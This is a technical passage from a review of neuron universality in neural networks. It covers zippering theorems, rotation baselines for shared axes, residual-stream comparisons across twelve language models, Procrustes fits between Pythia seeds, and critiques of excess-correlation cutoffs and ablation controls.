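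Yamins and Nayebi call their second theorem zippering. If two networks are weakly aligned at their final layer and each earlier layer is minimal, meaning roughly that it has no redundant neurons, the agreement spreads backwards from layer to layer. The exceptions form a set of measure zero among all possible parameter settings. Yamins and Nayebi developed key steps of the zippering proofs with ChatGPT-5.5-Pro and state that they checked all the final proofs themselves.

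Both theorems also have approximate versions, in which many neurons must still match closely if weak alignment holds with small errors. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the constants in these versions, which depend on the architecture and the size of the weights. Without those constants, one cannot tell how small the errors must be for the theorems to guarantee any matches in a real network.

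### Whether language models meet the conditions

Superposition makes weak alignment hard to achieve. In the earlier example with shifted pairs of features, the best linear prediction from one network accounts for only half the variance of a neuron in the other. More generally, if two runs compress many features into fewer dimensions in different ways, a linear map usually cannot convert one representation exactly into the other. Longon and colleagues found signs of this in their toy networks, where linear regression predicted one network's neurons better from the other network's sparse-autoencoder features than from that network's neurons. The neurons alone had therefore not given the regression full access to the features that the networks shared.

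A network in superposition can still meet the condition that the task uses most of the neurons, because it may need all of them. Yamins and Nayebi argue that $m_\ell/d_\ell$ is probably not tiny in real networks, because larger language models keep improving and so seem to use their extra capacity. This evidence is indirect, and they propose measuring the ratio more directly by pruning layers or retraining networks with narrower layers.

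Exact duplicates violate minimality, but they do little harm to a search for universal neurons because the search allows several neurons to share a partner. Near-duplicates are more of a problem for the approximate zippering theorem, which requires neurons to be clearly separated. In a large language model, many neurons might differ only slightly in the tokens that activate them.

The theorems cover ReLU and softplus, a smooth relative of the ReLU, but GPT-2 uses a common tanh approximation of the GELU. Yamins and Nayebi expect the result for adjacent layers to extend to the exact GELU without much difficulty, but zippering would need new mathematics. They add that the tanh approximation would need its own analysis. For transformers, their results apply to MLP neurons and attention heads but not to the individual coordinates of the residual stream.

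Two neurons whose pre-activations match perfectly up to a scale factor may still not produce a high excess correlation. In a ReLU network, that factor can be negative, in which case one neuron is active exactly when the other is off. If their pre-activations are normally distributed around zero, the two activations have a correlation of about −0.47, and a search for the highest signed correlation would miss the pair.

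The small share of universal neurons in GPT-2 therefore does not refute the theorems, because the models probably do not meet the conditions for a strong guarantee. The theory suggests that a wider layer should have a smaller guaranteed share if the task stays the same, since $d_\ell$ grows while $m_\ell$ may not. That would fit the lack of convergence in very wide ResNets and the lower share of universal neurons in medium GPT-2 than in small GPT-2. But width does not explain the low share in Pythia-160M. A more direct test would be to train networks of one size on tasks of increasing difficulty, with several seeds for each task, and measure whether the excess rises.

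## Measuring how far the axes are shared

An excess over the random-rotation baseline shows that a network's native axes match another network better than random axes do, but not how much better the match could be. Researchers have investigated this in two ways. They rotate a layer part of the way towards random axes and record how the match changes, and they search for the rotation that gives the highest match. They can then place the native axes on a scale from the random baseline to an estimated maximum.

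### Partial and optimal rotations

Khosla and Williams make partial rotations by drawing a random rotation matrix $\mathbf{Q}$ and raising it to a fractional power:

$$\mathbf{Q}^{\alpha} = \exp(\alpha \log \mathbf{Q}), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

Here exp and log are the matrix exponential and logarithm. At $\alpha = 0$ the axes stay where they are, and at $\alpha = 1$ the rotation is fully random. A rotation in many dimensions turns points within separate planes, each with its own angle, and $\mathbf{Q}^{\alpha}$ multiplies each angle by $\alpha$. In the earlier two-neuron example, a turn of 45 degrees lowered a match from 0.9 to 0.64. Half that rotation, 22.5 degrees, lowers it only to 0.83.

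For a large random rotation, the angles $\theta$ are spread almost evenly between −180 and 180 degrees. The cosine between a native axis and its partly rotated version is then close to the average of $\cos(\alpha\theta)$ over that range, which is $\sin(\pi\alpha)/(\pi\alpha)$. This equals 0.98 at $\alpha = 0.1$, 0.64 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and 0 at $\alpha = 1$. Even perfectly matched neurons should therefore lose little correlation when $\alpha$ is small, so a curve that starts out flat is not evidence that the axes are arbitrary.

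To estimate the ceiling, de Varda and colleagues search for

$$\mathbf{Q}^{*} = \operatorname*{argmax}_{\mathbf{Q}}\; s(\mathbf{X}\mathbf{Q}, \mathbf{Y})$$

where $\mathbf{X}$ holds one network's activations with one column per unit, $\mathbf{Y}$ holds the target's, and $s$ is the average best-match correlation. They start from the native basis, improve the rotation by gradient descent on training data, and score the result on held-out data. The search can stop at a local maximum, so the true ceiling may be higher than their estimate. With all three scores, the position of the native basis is

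$$\frac{s_{\text{native}} - s_{\text{random}}}{s_{\text{optimal}} - s_{\text{random}}}$$

which is 0 for arbitrary axes and 1 for axes that no rotation could improve.

The ceiling depends on whether two targets may share a partner. Suppose that neurons $u$ and $v$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Target $a$ has a correlation of 0.9 with $u$ and 0.4 with $v$, and target $b$ has the reverse. In the native basis, each target's best match is 0.9. A 45-degree rotation puts one axis halfway between $u$ and $v$, where it has a correlation of 0.92 with both targets, so the rotated basis scores higher if they can share that axis. If they can't, one target must be matched to the other axis, with a correlation of only 0.35. The average then falls to 0.64, and the native basis is the best one. De Varda's team allows sharing, so its optimal rotation can raise the score by placing a few axes where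 each correlates well with many targets.

### Image networks and sensory cortex

Khosla and Williams used partial rotation to decide between the two hypotheses described earlier. The match should fall as $\alpha$ increases if the convergent basis hypothesis is true, and stay level if the arbitrary basis hypothesis is true.

They measured the match with a score that does not let neurons share partners freely:

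$$s = \max_{\mathbf{P}} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,\rho_{ij}$$

The weight $P_{ij}$ is the share of the matching that goes to neurons $i$ and $j$. The weights for each neuron add up to $1/N_x$ in the first network and $1/N_y$ in the second, where $N_x$ and $N_y$ are the numbers of neurons. For networks of equal size, the score is the average correlation under the best one-to-one assignment. For networks of unequal size, the score avoids a bias towards wide networks. In the paper's example, two networks of three neurons have nothing in common, and a third network contains copies of all six neurons. A best-match search gives each small network a perfect score against the large one, whereas this method gives 0.5.

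Khosla and Williams mainly compared ResNet20 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 from different seeds. They also compared ResNet20 with VGG16, which has a different architecture, and networks trained on CIFAR-10 with networks trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. In each case, they examined an early and a late layer. The match was highest in the native basis and fell gradually with rotation, even when the architectures or training images differed. They present these results as curves without printed scores, so the evidence is the consistent fall rather than its exact size. The match is also averaged over neurons, so the fall could come from a few neurons or from most of them.

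The drop under rotation is compatible with Brown and colleagues' finding that trained ResNet-20 pairs matched less well than untrained ones, because the two controls hold different things fixed. Khosla and Williams claim only that the axes agree more than they would by chance, and describe the bases as similar but "obviously not identical".

In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to brains. They found consistent axes across individual people, across artificial networks with different architectures and learning objectives, and between brain systems and networks trained on the same sense. They also report that these axes have practical advantages, such as needing fewer active neurons and less downstream wiring. According to de Varda and colleagues, the study places the native axes of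 sensory cortex and image networks much closer to the optimum than those of language models. The full study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026.

### Twelve language models

De Varda's team compared 12 models from six families: four sizes of GPT-2, three of Mamba, two of LLaMA-3.2, and one each of Gemma-3, Qwen-3 and Pythia. The models range from 124 million to about 3 billion parameters. Mamba is a state-space model, which processes text without attention. The units are coordinates of the residual stream, read after each block, so no elementwise nonlinearity acts directly on them.

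The researchers ran 627 sentences through the models and averaged each unit's activations over the tokens of each sentence. They left out the first token, and the last one if it was punctuation or a special marker. In most of the models, activations at these tokens were orders of magnitude larger than elsewhere, and including them had inflated the results, which is another instance of the dominant direction problem.

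For each unit in the target model, the researchers chose the source unit with the highest absolute correlation on 60 percent of the sentences, then measured that pair's correlation on a separate 20 percent. This separation matters because there are so few sentences. Correlations between unrelated units over 376 independent sentences have a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the best of 768 candidates, the width of the smallest models, would typically reach 0.17 by chance. On new sentences, the correlation of such a chance match would average zero. Gurnee and colleagues did not need held-out text because they had 100 million tokens.

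Pythia-160M was compared with each of the other 11 models and with a second Pythia-160M trained from another seed, making 12 pairs. The average match was 0.27 in the native basis and 0.25 after a full random rotation. The difference was 0.021 (95 percent confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) and was positive in all 12 pairs. It hardly varied with depth, going from 0.0216 a quarter of the way through the network to 0.0196 at the end.

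The results are strikingly consistent across the 12 pairs, but the pairs aren't independent. All of them include Pythia-160M, so if its axes were unusual, every comparison would be affected. The gap between native and random axes is also small, since random axes reproduce more than nine tenths of the native match. Most of the correlation between units in different models therefore comes from information that the models share in any basis.

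Two seeds of Pythia-160M had the highest native match, at 0.30, but rotation reduced it by about as much as in the other comparisons. Sharing an architecture and training data therefore raised the match without noticeably raising the part that depends on the axes.

For model-to-model matching, de Varda and colleagues plot the optimal scores but do not give their numerical values. The optimal rotation beat the native basis by a wide margin in every model, and they conclude that the axes are "partially canonical".

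### Voxels and linguistic features

The same procedure works with any target that gives one number per sentence or word. In one test, the targets were voxels, small volumes of brain tissue, in functional MRI recordings of people reading the same 627 sentences. De Varda's team selected the 20 percent of voxels with the most repeatable responses in each person's language network. Rotation lowered the average correlation between a voxel and its best-matching unit from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other. The correlation fell for all 12 models in both experiments. Measurement noise limits these scores, because even the selected voxels had average correlations of only 0.089 and 0.131 between repeated sessions.

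A check with all the language voxels supplies the three numbers needed to place the native basis on the scale:

| Experiment | Random | Native | Optimal | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (384 sentences) | 0.037 | 0.044 | 0.057 | 0.35 |
| Second (243 sentences) | 0.036 | 0.047 | 0.067 | 0.35 |

The native axes are about a third of the way from random to optimal in both experiments. Rounding alone could change either fraction by several hundredths.

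The researchers also tested whether single units track linguistic properties. Three sets of items contrasted correct examples with faulty ones: endings on invented words, 12 kinds of grammatical construction, and statements about word categories (caterpillars are insects, not gems). Two more sets used human ratings of 13,372 words on six perceptual and three emotional dimensions.

| Target | Native minus random | Models with a positive gap | Optimal score |
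|---|---|---|---|
| Endings on invented words | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
| Grammatical constructions | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Word categories | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
| Perceptual ratings | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
| Emotional ratings | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

The optimal scores are far above the native ones, but they are easy to reach for these targets. When there is only one target, the best rotation turns one axis onto the direction that best predicts it, so the optimal score is the accuracy of an ordinary linear readout, apart from errors in the fit. The researchers were concerned that each task had its own optimal rotation, so they fitted a single rotation to all 16 tasks, which reproduced the separate scores to within 0.015. However, the 16 tasks contain only 23 targets, and even the smallest models have 768 axes. The high optimal scores mainly reflect how much linguistic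 information a linear readout can extract. Matching another model is harder, because a single rotation has to suit hundreds of target units.

When the researchers used linear readouts to predict each linguistic property from all the units together, the weights had higher kurtosis in the native basis than after rotation, in every model. This means the readouts relied heavily on a few units. The researchers suggest that such sparse readouts reduce interference between different kinds of information, but they did not test this.

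### When the gap appears

De Varda and colleagues tested whether the gap between native and random axes exists before training. They compared pairs of Pythia models with different seeds at 29 points in training, for five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Before training, the gap averaged 0.003, with a confidence interval that included zero. After 143,000 steps, it averaged 0.014 and had grown in all five sizes. Most of the growth came after step 30,000.

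In the four larger sizes, the native, random and optimal match scores all peaked between steps 500 and 2,000, then fell and only partly recovered. The gap kept growing slowly throughout. For part of training, the native match therefore showed declining agreement between the seeds, while the share of that agreement that depended on the axes increased. The previous section illustrated this divergence with invented numbers.

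Another check matched on signed correlations. The main conclusions held, but the gap became marginal in the second brain experiment. The researchers traced the change to the largest GPT-2 model. In its late layers, all units vary with the same sign along one shared direction. Rotated axes can point either way along that direction, so some of them correlate positively with any given voxel. The native units all point the same way, which puts them at a disadvantage unrelated to what they represent.

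### Axes without a nonlinearity

Elementwise nonlinearities are the simplest explanation for privileged axes, and Yamins and Nayebi's theorem on adjacent layers depends on these nonlinearities. Yet de Varda's team found a gap in the residual stream, which has no elementwise nonlinearities.

Robinson and Bonner (2025), in *What governs the emergence of brain-like specialized neurons in artificial neural networks?*, found a similar exception in vision models. They used activations from five architectures, including vision transformers, to predict one person's functional MRI responses to photographs. They fitted one regression on all the units, then a second on only the units with the largest weights in the first, and recorded how well the second predicted new responses. Repeating this with different numbers of units shows how much the predictive information is concentrated in a few of them.

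A rotation leaves the first regression equally accurate but can spread its weights over more units. Robinson and Bonner therefore placed each model on a scale much like the one above, with random rotations at the bottom and the model's principal components at the top. Principal components capture as much variance as possible in few dimensions. In some transformers, a small group of native units predicted brain responses as well as the same number of principal components did, even though no nonlinearity acts on those layers' outputs. Among networks with the same transformer architecture, those trained to match images with text, or trained on images without labels, concentrated the information more than those trained to classify labelled images.

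These results come from a single participant and measure how concentrated brain-related information is, without comparing axes between networks. They still count against the claim that a layer needs its own nonlinearity to have special axes, but the nonlinearities inside each transformer block could have an indirect effect. De Varda and colleagues propose a possible mechanism as a hypothesis for future work. The Adam training algorithm scales the update of each weight separately, including the weights through which MLP neurons write to the residual stream. If a residual coordinate receives most of its input from a few MLP neurons, it may take on their pattern of activity, and if those neurons recur in other models, the coordinate may recur too.

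An experiment also supports the case for the nonlinearity. In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) trained 180 small image classifiers on CIFAR-10, with an added term in the training objective that pushed one layer either towards or away from the axes of a reference network. For every layer, networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate than those pushed away, and the difference was larger in deeper layers. The researchers interpret this as evidence that particular axes help a network with nonlinear activation functions. But their alignment term was based on the soft-matching measure, which also responds to differences in what a layer represents, so a network pushed away from the reference could lower its score by losing useful information as well as by changing its axes. A stronger test would hold the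 information fixed and penalise only the choice of axes.

### A fitted rotation between Pythia seeds

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* seems at first to contradict the finding of shared axes. It reports that independently trained transformers have residual streams that differ by an essentially random rotation. The evidence comes from nine seeds of Pythia-70M and some much smaller models. For each pair of seeds, the study finds the rotation that brings their activations closest together:

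$$\mathbf{R} = \operatorname*{argmin}_{\mathbf{O}}\;\lVert \mathbf{A}_N\mathbf{O} - \mathbf{A}_0\rVert_F$$

Here $\mathbf{A}_0$ and $\mathbf{A}_N$ hold the two models' activations on the same tokens, $\mathbf{O}$ ranges over all orthogonal matrices, and the norm is the square root of the sum of squared entries. This is called a Procrustes fit.

The study then trains a sparse autoencoder on the model from one seed and applies it to both models. Without the rotation, the same feature correlates at only 0.009 to 0.075 across seeds, depending on the place in the network. After the rotation, the correlation rises to 0.252 to 0.437. The autoencoder also explains 85 to 99 percent of the variance in the second model's activations after the rotation, whereas before it the reconstruction was worse than a constant guess at most internal layers.

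The near-zero correlations are weak evidence about whether the axes match. They compare features with the same index, computed by an autoencoder built for the first model's coordinates in their original order. If the second model had the same axes in a different order, the autoencoder would fail in the same way, but a best-match search would find every counterpart. De Varda's team could find a correlation of 0.25 even after random rotation because it searched hundreds of candidates for each unit.

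The evidence that $\mathbf{R}$ is random has a similar weakness, because it does not distinguish arbitrary axes from shared axes in a different order. The average distance of $\mathbf{R}$ from the identity matrix is 31.99, compared with about 32.00 for a uniformly random rotation in 512 dimensions and about 31.97 for a random reordering of the 512 axes. The study also shows that the eigenvalues of $\mathbf{R}$ spread around the unit circle like those of a random rotation, but the eigenvalues of a random reordering are also spread evenly enough to pass the same statistical test.

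A third check measures how close the fitted rotation $\mathbf{R}$ is to a reordering of the axes. The study found that the closest reordering was at a distance of 29.6, only about 7 percent nearer than the identity. If the seeds shared all their axes, this distance would be close to 0. The fitted rotation is therefore far from a reordering, and most of the agreement between the seeds lies along directions that cross many native axes. The study attributes the 7 percent improvement to the search, which will always find some reordering that fits slightly better. A rough calculation for a random rotation gives a distance of about 29.8 or a little more. The published value is slightly lower, which is consistent with a weak tendency towards shared axes, but also with a random rotation if the search could flip the signs of axes.

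Both studies thus find the larger effect, that a fitted rotation recovers much more agreement than the native axes provide, but they differ over whether the native axes have any advantage at all. If the relation between seeds were uniformly random, the gap would be zero, but de Varda and colleagues found gaps of 0.009 to 0.017 in fully trained Pythia models, including the 70-million-parameter size. A difference that small would be hard to detect in the overall shape of a fitted rotation. Measuring it requires comparing native and rotated matches directly, which *Polymorphism Is Rotation* does not do.

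### Averages over coordinates and counts of neurons

An average gap of 0.021 is taken over all units, so it can be far below the cutoff of 0.5 that Gurnee and colleagues use for universal neurons even when a small group of units match strongly. The gap would be 0.021 if every unit matched slightly better in the native basis and none passed the cutoff, but also if 3 percent of units matched 0.7 better and the rest showed no difference.

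MLP neurons also usually have sparser activity than residual coordinates, which add up the outputs of many layers. A random rotation destroys this sparsity, so a small gap in the residual stream is no reason to expect a small excess among MLP neurons.

Averaging activity over sentences also makes it less skewed. A neuron that is on for 1 percent of tokens has a skew of about 9.8, but its average over a 12-token sentence has a skew of about 2.8 if its active tokens fall independently. A neuron that responds to one rare word might not respond at all, because 627 sentences of that length contain only about 7,500 tokens. Gurnee's team recorded every token separately in a sample more than 10,000 times as large, where even a neuron active once in a million tokens would respond about 100 times.

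All but one of the 12 model pairs in the residual-stream study differ in architecture or size, whereas the models in the GPT-2 study differ only in seed. To compare MLP neurons and residual coordinates directly, researchers could record both on the same tokens in a set of models that differ only in seed. They would need the full distribution of native, random and optimal matches for each kind of unit, because an average hides the neurons that the cutoff is meant to find.

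## Why few neurons pass the threshold

A neuron can miss the cutoff of 0.5 because no neuron in the other models matches it well, or because random axes match it almost as well as its best partner does. The rotated baseline is practically always positive, so a neuron whose best match is 0.5 or lower fails whatever its baseline is. A neuron with a higher best match fails only if the subtraction brings it below the cutoff. The share of neurons that fail because of the subtraction is therefore

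$$P(b > 0.5) - P(\varrho > 0.5)$$

Here $P$ is a share of the model's neurons, $b$ is a neuron's best-match correlation averaged over the comparison models, and $\varrho$ is its excess correlation. In GPT-2 medium the second term is about 1.2 percent. Gurnee and colleagues chart the distribution of $b$ but don't print the share above 0.5, so we can't tell from their published numbers how the failures divide. Counting the neurons with $b$ above 0.5 in their public data would give the missing term.

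The subtraction makes the test stricter than a cutoff of 0.5 suggests, because it raises the match that a neuron needs:

| Rotated baseline | Best match needed | Variance that this match accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | above 0.55 | 30% |
| 0.20 | above 0.70 | 49% |
| 0.30 | above 0.80 | 64% |
| 0.40 | above 0.90 | 81% |
| 0.50 | above 1.00 | impossible |

To pass the threshold, a neuron with a baseline of 0.30 needs a partner that accounts for more than twice as much of its variance as it would need with a baseline of 0.05.

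### The ceiling on the excess

The last row of the table follows from the fact that a correlation can't exceed 1. If $\bar{b}_i$ is neuron $i$'s average baseline, then

$$\varrho_i \le 1 - \bar{b}_i$$

so a neuron with a baseline of 0.5 or more fails even if every comparison model contains an exact copy of it. In the idealised layer with 50 equal dimensions, for example, a perfectly predictable neuron has a baseline of about 0.56, which leaves at most 0.44 for the excess.

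Three invented neurons show how the ceiling affects a ranking. The last column divides the excess by the largest value it could have. This ratio is only an illustration and isn't an established measure of universality.

| Neuron | Best match | Baseline | Difference | Difference ÷ (1 − baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Y | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Z | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

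X ranks first by the difference and is the only one of the three to pass at 0.5. Y ranks first by the rescaled score, and both X and Y pass. Y's partner accounts for 90 percent of its variance, while X's accounts for 36 percent, so it would be odd to conclude that only X has a counterpart. However, random axes already reach a correlation of 0.50 with Y, so less of its match depends on the neuron basis. The difference measures how much correlation the native axes add, and the rescaled score expresses that gain as a fraction of the most they could add.

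The rescaled score, however, becomes unstable when the baseline is high. With a best match of 0.97 and a baseline of 0.95, the score is 0.40. If a new random draw moved the baseline to 0.94 or 0.96, the score would change to 0.50 or 0.25, while the difference between the best match and the baseline would change by only 0.01.

### Moving the cutoff

Nandan and colleagues measured how much the share depends on the cutoff. They took Stanford's five small GPT-2 models at 100,000, 200,000 and 300,000 training steps, which are a quarter, a half and three quarters of the full run. With model a as the reference, they computed the excess correlation on 5 million tokens from a version of the Pile without copyrighted material. The table gives the percentage of neurons above each cutoff:

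| Training steps | Above 0.4 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 9.58 | 4.74 | 2.00 |
| 200,000 | 10.99 | 5.56 | 2.35 |
| 300,000 | 11.33 | 5.71 | 2.41 |

At 300,000 steps, these percentages correspond to about 4,200, 2,100 and 890 of the model's 36,864 neurons. Lowering the cutoff from 0.5 to 0.4 doubles the number of universal neurons, and raising it to 0.6 removes 58 percent of them. These figures give no sign of a natural boundary at 0.5 between universal neurons and the rest.

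The trend over training hardly depends on the cutoff. Between the first and last checkpoints, the share of neurons that passed grew by 18 to 21 percent at all three cutoffs, mostly in the first half of that period. Nandan's team describes universal neurons as emerging early, but its first checkpoint comes a quarter of the way through training, when the share at 0.5 had already reached 83 percent of its value at the last checkpoint. Earlier checkpoints would be needed to tell when these neurons appeared.

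These percentages come from the first version of the paper, which labels neurons separately for each of the four pairs of models and then averages the four shares. The second version averages each neuron's excess over the four pairs and applies the threshold to that average, as in the original GPT-2 study. A neuron with excesses of 0.6, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 averages 0.45, so it fails the second rule, but it counts as universal in two of the four pairs under the first.

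The labelling rule may partly explain why 5.71 percent is higher than the 4.16 percent that Gurnee's team found in small GPT-2. The studies also used different amounts of text, and Nandan's team used models that had not finished training. Very small differences in correlation could produce the gap. If the share falls smoothly between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 0.6, it reaches 4.16 percent at about 0.54. A figure such as "4 percent of neurons are universal" is therefore meaningful only with its cutoff, labelling rule and text.

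### Do universal neurons persist, and do they matter more?

A label that depended mostly on noise would change from one checkpoint to the next. Nandan and colleagues found that more than 80 percent of universal neurons kept the label at the next checkpoint, compared with only about 6 percent if labels were reassigned at random each time. The figure was consistently above 90 percent in the last two layers, while layers in the middle of the network were less stable.

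Some of the turnover probably comes from neurons near the cutoff. More than half of the universal neurons at 300,000 steps had an excess between 0.5 and 0.6, so a small change in excess could drop many of them below the cutoff without any change in what they respond to. High persistence is also less surprising here than it would be across seeds, because the later checkpoint continues training from the earlier one's weights. The study gives no comparable figure for how stable the other neurons' activity was.

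To test whether universal neurons matter to the model's predictions, the researchers set their outputs to zero and recorded the increase in the model's prediction error. They also measured the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its new ones. If a vocabulary token $x$ had probability $p_x$ before the removal and $q_x$ after it, the divergence at one position in the text is

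$$\sum_x p_x\,(\log p_x - \log q_x)$$

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, and the researchers averaged it over positions. The result is zero if the predictions stay the same and grows as they differ more. Removing all the universal neurons changed the predictions substantially, and removing those in the first layer had by far the largest effect. The paper reports that removing all the non-universal neurons changed them very little. The pattern was similar at cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6. Nandan's team concludes that universal neurons are core components of the model's learned algorithm.

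This experiment's control group makes the conclusion hard to accept as it stands. The paper doesn't mention matching the groups in size, and "all non-universal neurons" would be about 34,800 neurons, compared with about 2,100 universal ones. Taken literally, the result means that small GPT-2 predicts almost as well with 94 percent of its MLP neurons switched off. That would be remarkable, and it's more likely that the control removed fewer neurons than the description implies, or that the two removals differed in some other way.

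A matched control would remove equal numbers of universal and non-universal neurons from the same layers. It should also match the size of their weights, because universal neurons tend to have larger weights, and removing them would change the residual stream more for that reason alone. Until someone runs such a test, the first-layer result is the more believable part, because many universal neurons in early layers respond to particular tokens, and every later layer builds on that information.

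### What distinguishes the neurons that pass

Gurnee and colleagues compared universal neurons with the other neurons in the same layer in GPT-2 small, GPT-2 medium and Pythia-160M. They expressed each property as a percentile within the layer so that differences between layers would not distort the comparison. Universal neurons usually had large weights and a large negative input bias, in addition to the high skew and kurtosis described earlier.

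Large weights are indirect evidence that a neuron is important. Weight decay, a standard part of training, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the squared weights, so a neuron with large weights should be reducing the prediction error enough to offset the penalty. However, Gurnee's team found that most of the neurons with the very largest weights were relatively uninteresting ones that respond to the start of a sequence.

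The negative bias lowers the pre-activation, the neuron's value before the nonlinearity, so the neuron is active less often. If a pre-activation is normally distributed with a mean of zero, it is positive on half of all tokens. Lowering the mean by two standard deviations reduces this to 2.3 percent. Universal neurons have a low mean pre-activation and occasional very high values, as you would expect of a neuron that responds to a single rare feature.

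A negative bias also makes two neurons easier to match. Suppose that neurons in two networks detect the same feature, which is present on 1 percent of tokens and adds 10 to each pre-activation. Everything else adds normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the noise in one network is unrelated to the noise in the other. For simplicity, let the nonlinearity be a ReLU. The correlation between the neurons depends on where one measures it and on the bias:

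| Point of measurement | Input bias | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Before the ReLU | any | 0.50 |
| After the ReLU | 0 | 0.72 |
| After the ReLU | −5 | 0.96 |

With a bias of 0, the noise passes through the ReLU on about half of the tokens and lowers the correlation. With a bias of −5, almost all of the noise stays below zero, so both neurons output zero on almost all tokens without the feature. Both networks detect the feature equally well in all three rows, so part of the association between negative bias and universality may come from the bias hiding differences between networks rather than from a difference in what the neurons detect.

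### Why the test favours sparse neurons

Sparse neurons also benefit from a low baseline, because they can't correlate strongly with the nearly normal coordinates that a rotation produces. For on-off neurons, the earlier formula for the highest possible correlation gives:

| Tokens on which the neuron is on | Highest possible baseline | Lowest possible excess for an exact copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11 | 0.89 |
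| 1% | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 5% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 |

An on-off neuron that is on for less than about 6 percent of tokens always passes if the other models contain exact copies of it. Even with exact copies, a neuron that is on for half of all tokens might fail, depending on how closely it follows the other layer's strong directions. These limits assume that the rotated coordinates are close to normally distributed, which would not be true in a layer with one dominant direction.

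The ceiling thus mainly affects neurons that are active much of the time. These neurons are also harder to match, because their correlation depends on how closely graded differences in activation match between two networks across much of the text. A neuron for a rare word needs a partner that responds to the same few tokens and is quiet elsewhere, and training two networks on the same text with the same tokenizer would plausibly produce one.

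Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, found that sparse token detectors are also common in the OPT family. They examined models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters and recorded only whether each neuron was active. In the early part of the network, activity was sparse, and many neurons detected particular tokens or short token sequences. They did not compare seeds, so their work doesn't show that these detectors recur, but it suggests that larger models also contain many neurons of the kind that the excess correlation is best at finding.

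Many neurons in the OPT models are "dead", meaning they were never active on a large and varied collection of text. Because these models use the ReLU, a dead neuron's activation is zero throughout that text, and its correlation with any other neuron is undefined. A count of universal neurons would have to exclude dead neurons or count them as non-universal, and the reported percentage could depend heavily on that choice.

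### Features without a single partner

Superposition and polysemantic neurons can keep the best match low even when two networks represent the same features. Suppose that one neuron responds equally to $m$ features, another responds equally to $n$, and they have $k$ features in common. If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the neurons' correlation is

$$\frac{k}{\sqrt{mn}}$$

With a baseline of 0.05, a neuron passes only if its correlation with a partner exceeds 0.55. A neuron that responds to three features must share at least two of them with a partner that also responds to three (0.67). A neuron that responds to four features must share at least three with a partner that also responds to four, because sharing two gives only 0.50. A neuron that responds to a single feature can pass if its partner responds to that feature and two others (0.58), but not if the partner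 responds to three others (0.50).

In an extreme case, every neuron fails although the layers contain exactly the same information. Let one network have four neurons with activations $f_1$ to $f_4$, each following a single feature, and let the other network's activations be

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & -1 & 1 & -1\\ 1 & 1 & -1 & -1\\ 1 & -1 & -1 & 1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}f_1\\ f_2\\ f_3\\ f_4\end{pmatrix}$$

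up to a constant that keeps them positive. Every neuron in one network then has a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5 with every neuron in the other, so none can have an excess above 0.5. But the first of the original neurons is exactly half the sum of the second network's four, and similar sums recover the other three. A search for single partners finds at most a quarter of each neuron's variance, and a linear prediction from the whole layer finds all of it.

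How much of this happens in GPT-2 is uncertain. The pre-activations of non-universal neurons are usually close to normally distributed, with a kurtosis near 3. A neuron that mixed a handful of sparse features would have a much higher kurtosis. If each feature is present on 1 percent of tokens, independently of the others, a neuron that responds equally to three of them has a kurtosis of about 35. With about a hundred such features, the kurtosis falls to 4.

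Most neurons therefore don't look like simple combinations of two or three rare features. They may add up many weak influences, or follow broad properties of the text that vary on every token. Or a neuron may respond to a few features while interference from the rest of the residual stream dominates its pre-activation. If the three features account for only a tenth of the variance and normally distributed interference accounts for the rest, the kurtosis falls from 35 to about 3.3. The nonlinearity could then remove much of the interference, so we can't tell which of the three explanations is right from the shape of the pre-activations alone.

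### Neurons that are almost always active

A different explanation may apply to neurons that are active on nearly every token. Gurnee and colleagues found that almost all of these neurons have input and output weights that point in nearly opposite directions. They occur mostly in the first quarter of the network and have low excess correlation. Such a neuron reads from the residual stream along one direction and writes back in roughly the opposite direction, which would tend to shrink the stream's component along that direction. Gurnee and colleagues list this pattern among the results they don't fully understand.

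The algebra of an MLP layer suggests one reason why these neurons might not recur. The GELU passes large positive values through almost unchanged, so a group of neurons whose pre-activations are always well above zero is nearly linear. Rotating the group's pre-activations and undoing the rotation in the output weights would then leave the layer's output almost unchanged, provided that the rotated values also stay positive:

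$$\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{out}}\mathbf{R}^{\top}(\mathbf{R}\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{R}\mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{in}}) = \mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{out}}(\mathbf{W}_{\mathrm{in}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\mathrm{in}})$$

The layer as a whole has a privileged basis, but among the always-active neurons the nonlinearity does little to favour one set of axes over another, so two training runs could perform the same computation with differently rotated neurons. No one appears to have tested this explanation. If it is correct, fitting a rotation to the always-active neurons alone would greatly improve their match across seeds.

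### Near-duplicates among universal neurons

The number of neurons above the cutoff can exceed the number of distinct functions that recur. Gurnee and colleagues were surprised by how many universal neurons seemed to duplicate others in the same model. For instance, several neurons may respond to the same word. Because neurons can share a partner, ten near-duplicates in model a would all pass if each comparison model had just one neuron of that kind.

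It seems wasteful to use several neurons where one with larger output weights would do, and Gurnee's team considers five possible reasons:

- Weight decay may encourage the model to spread a computation over several neurons.
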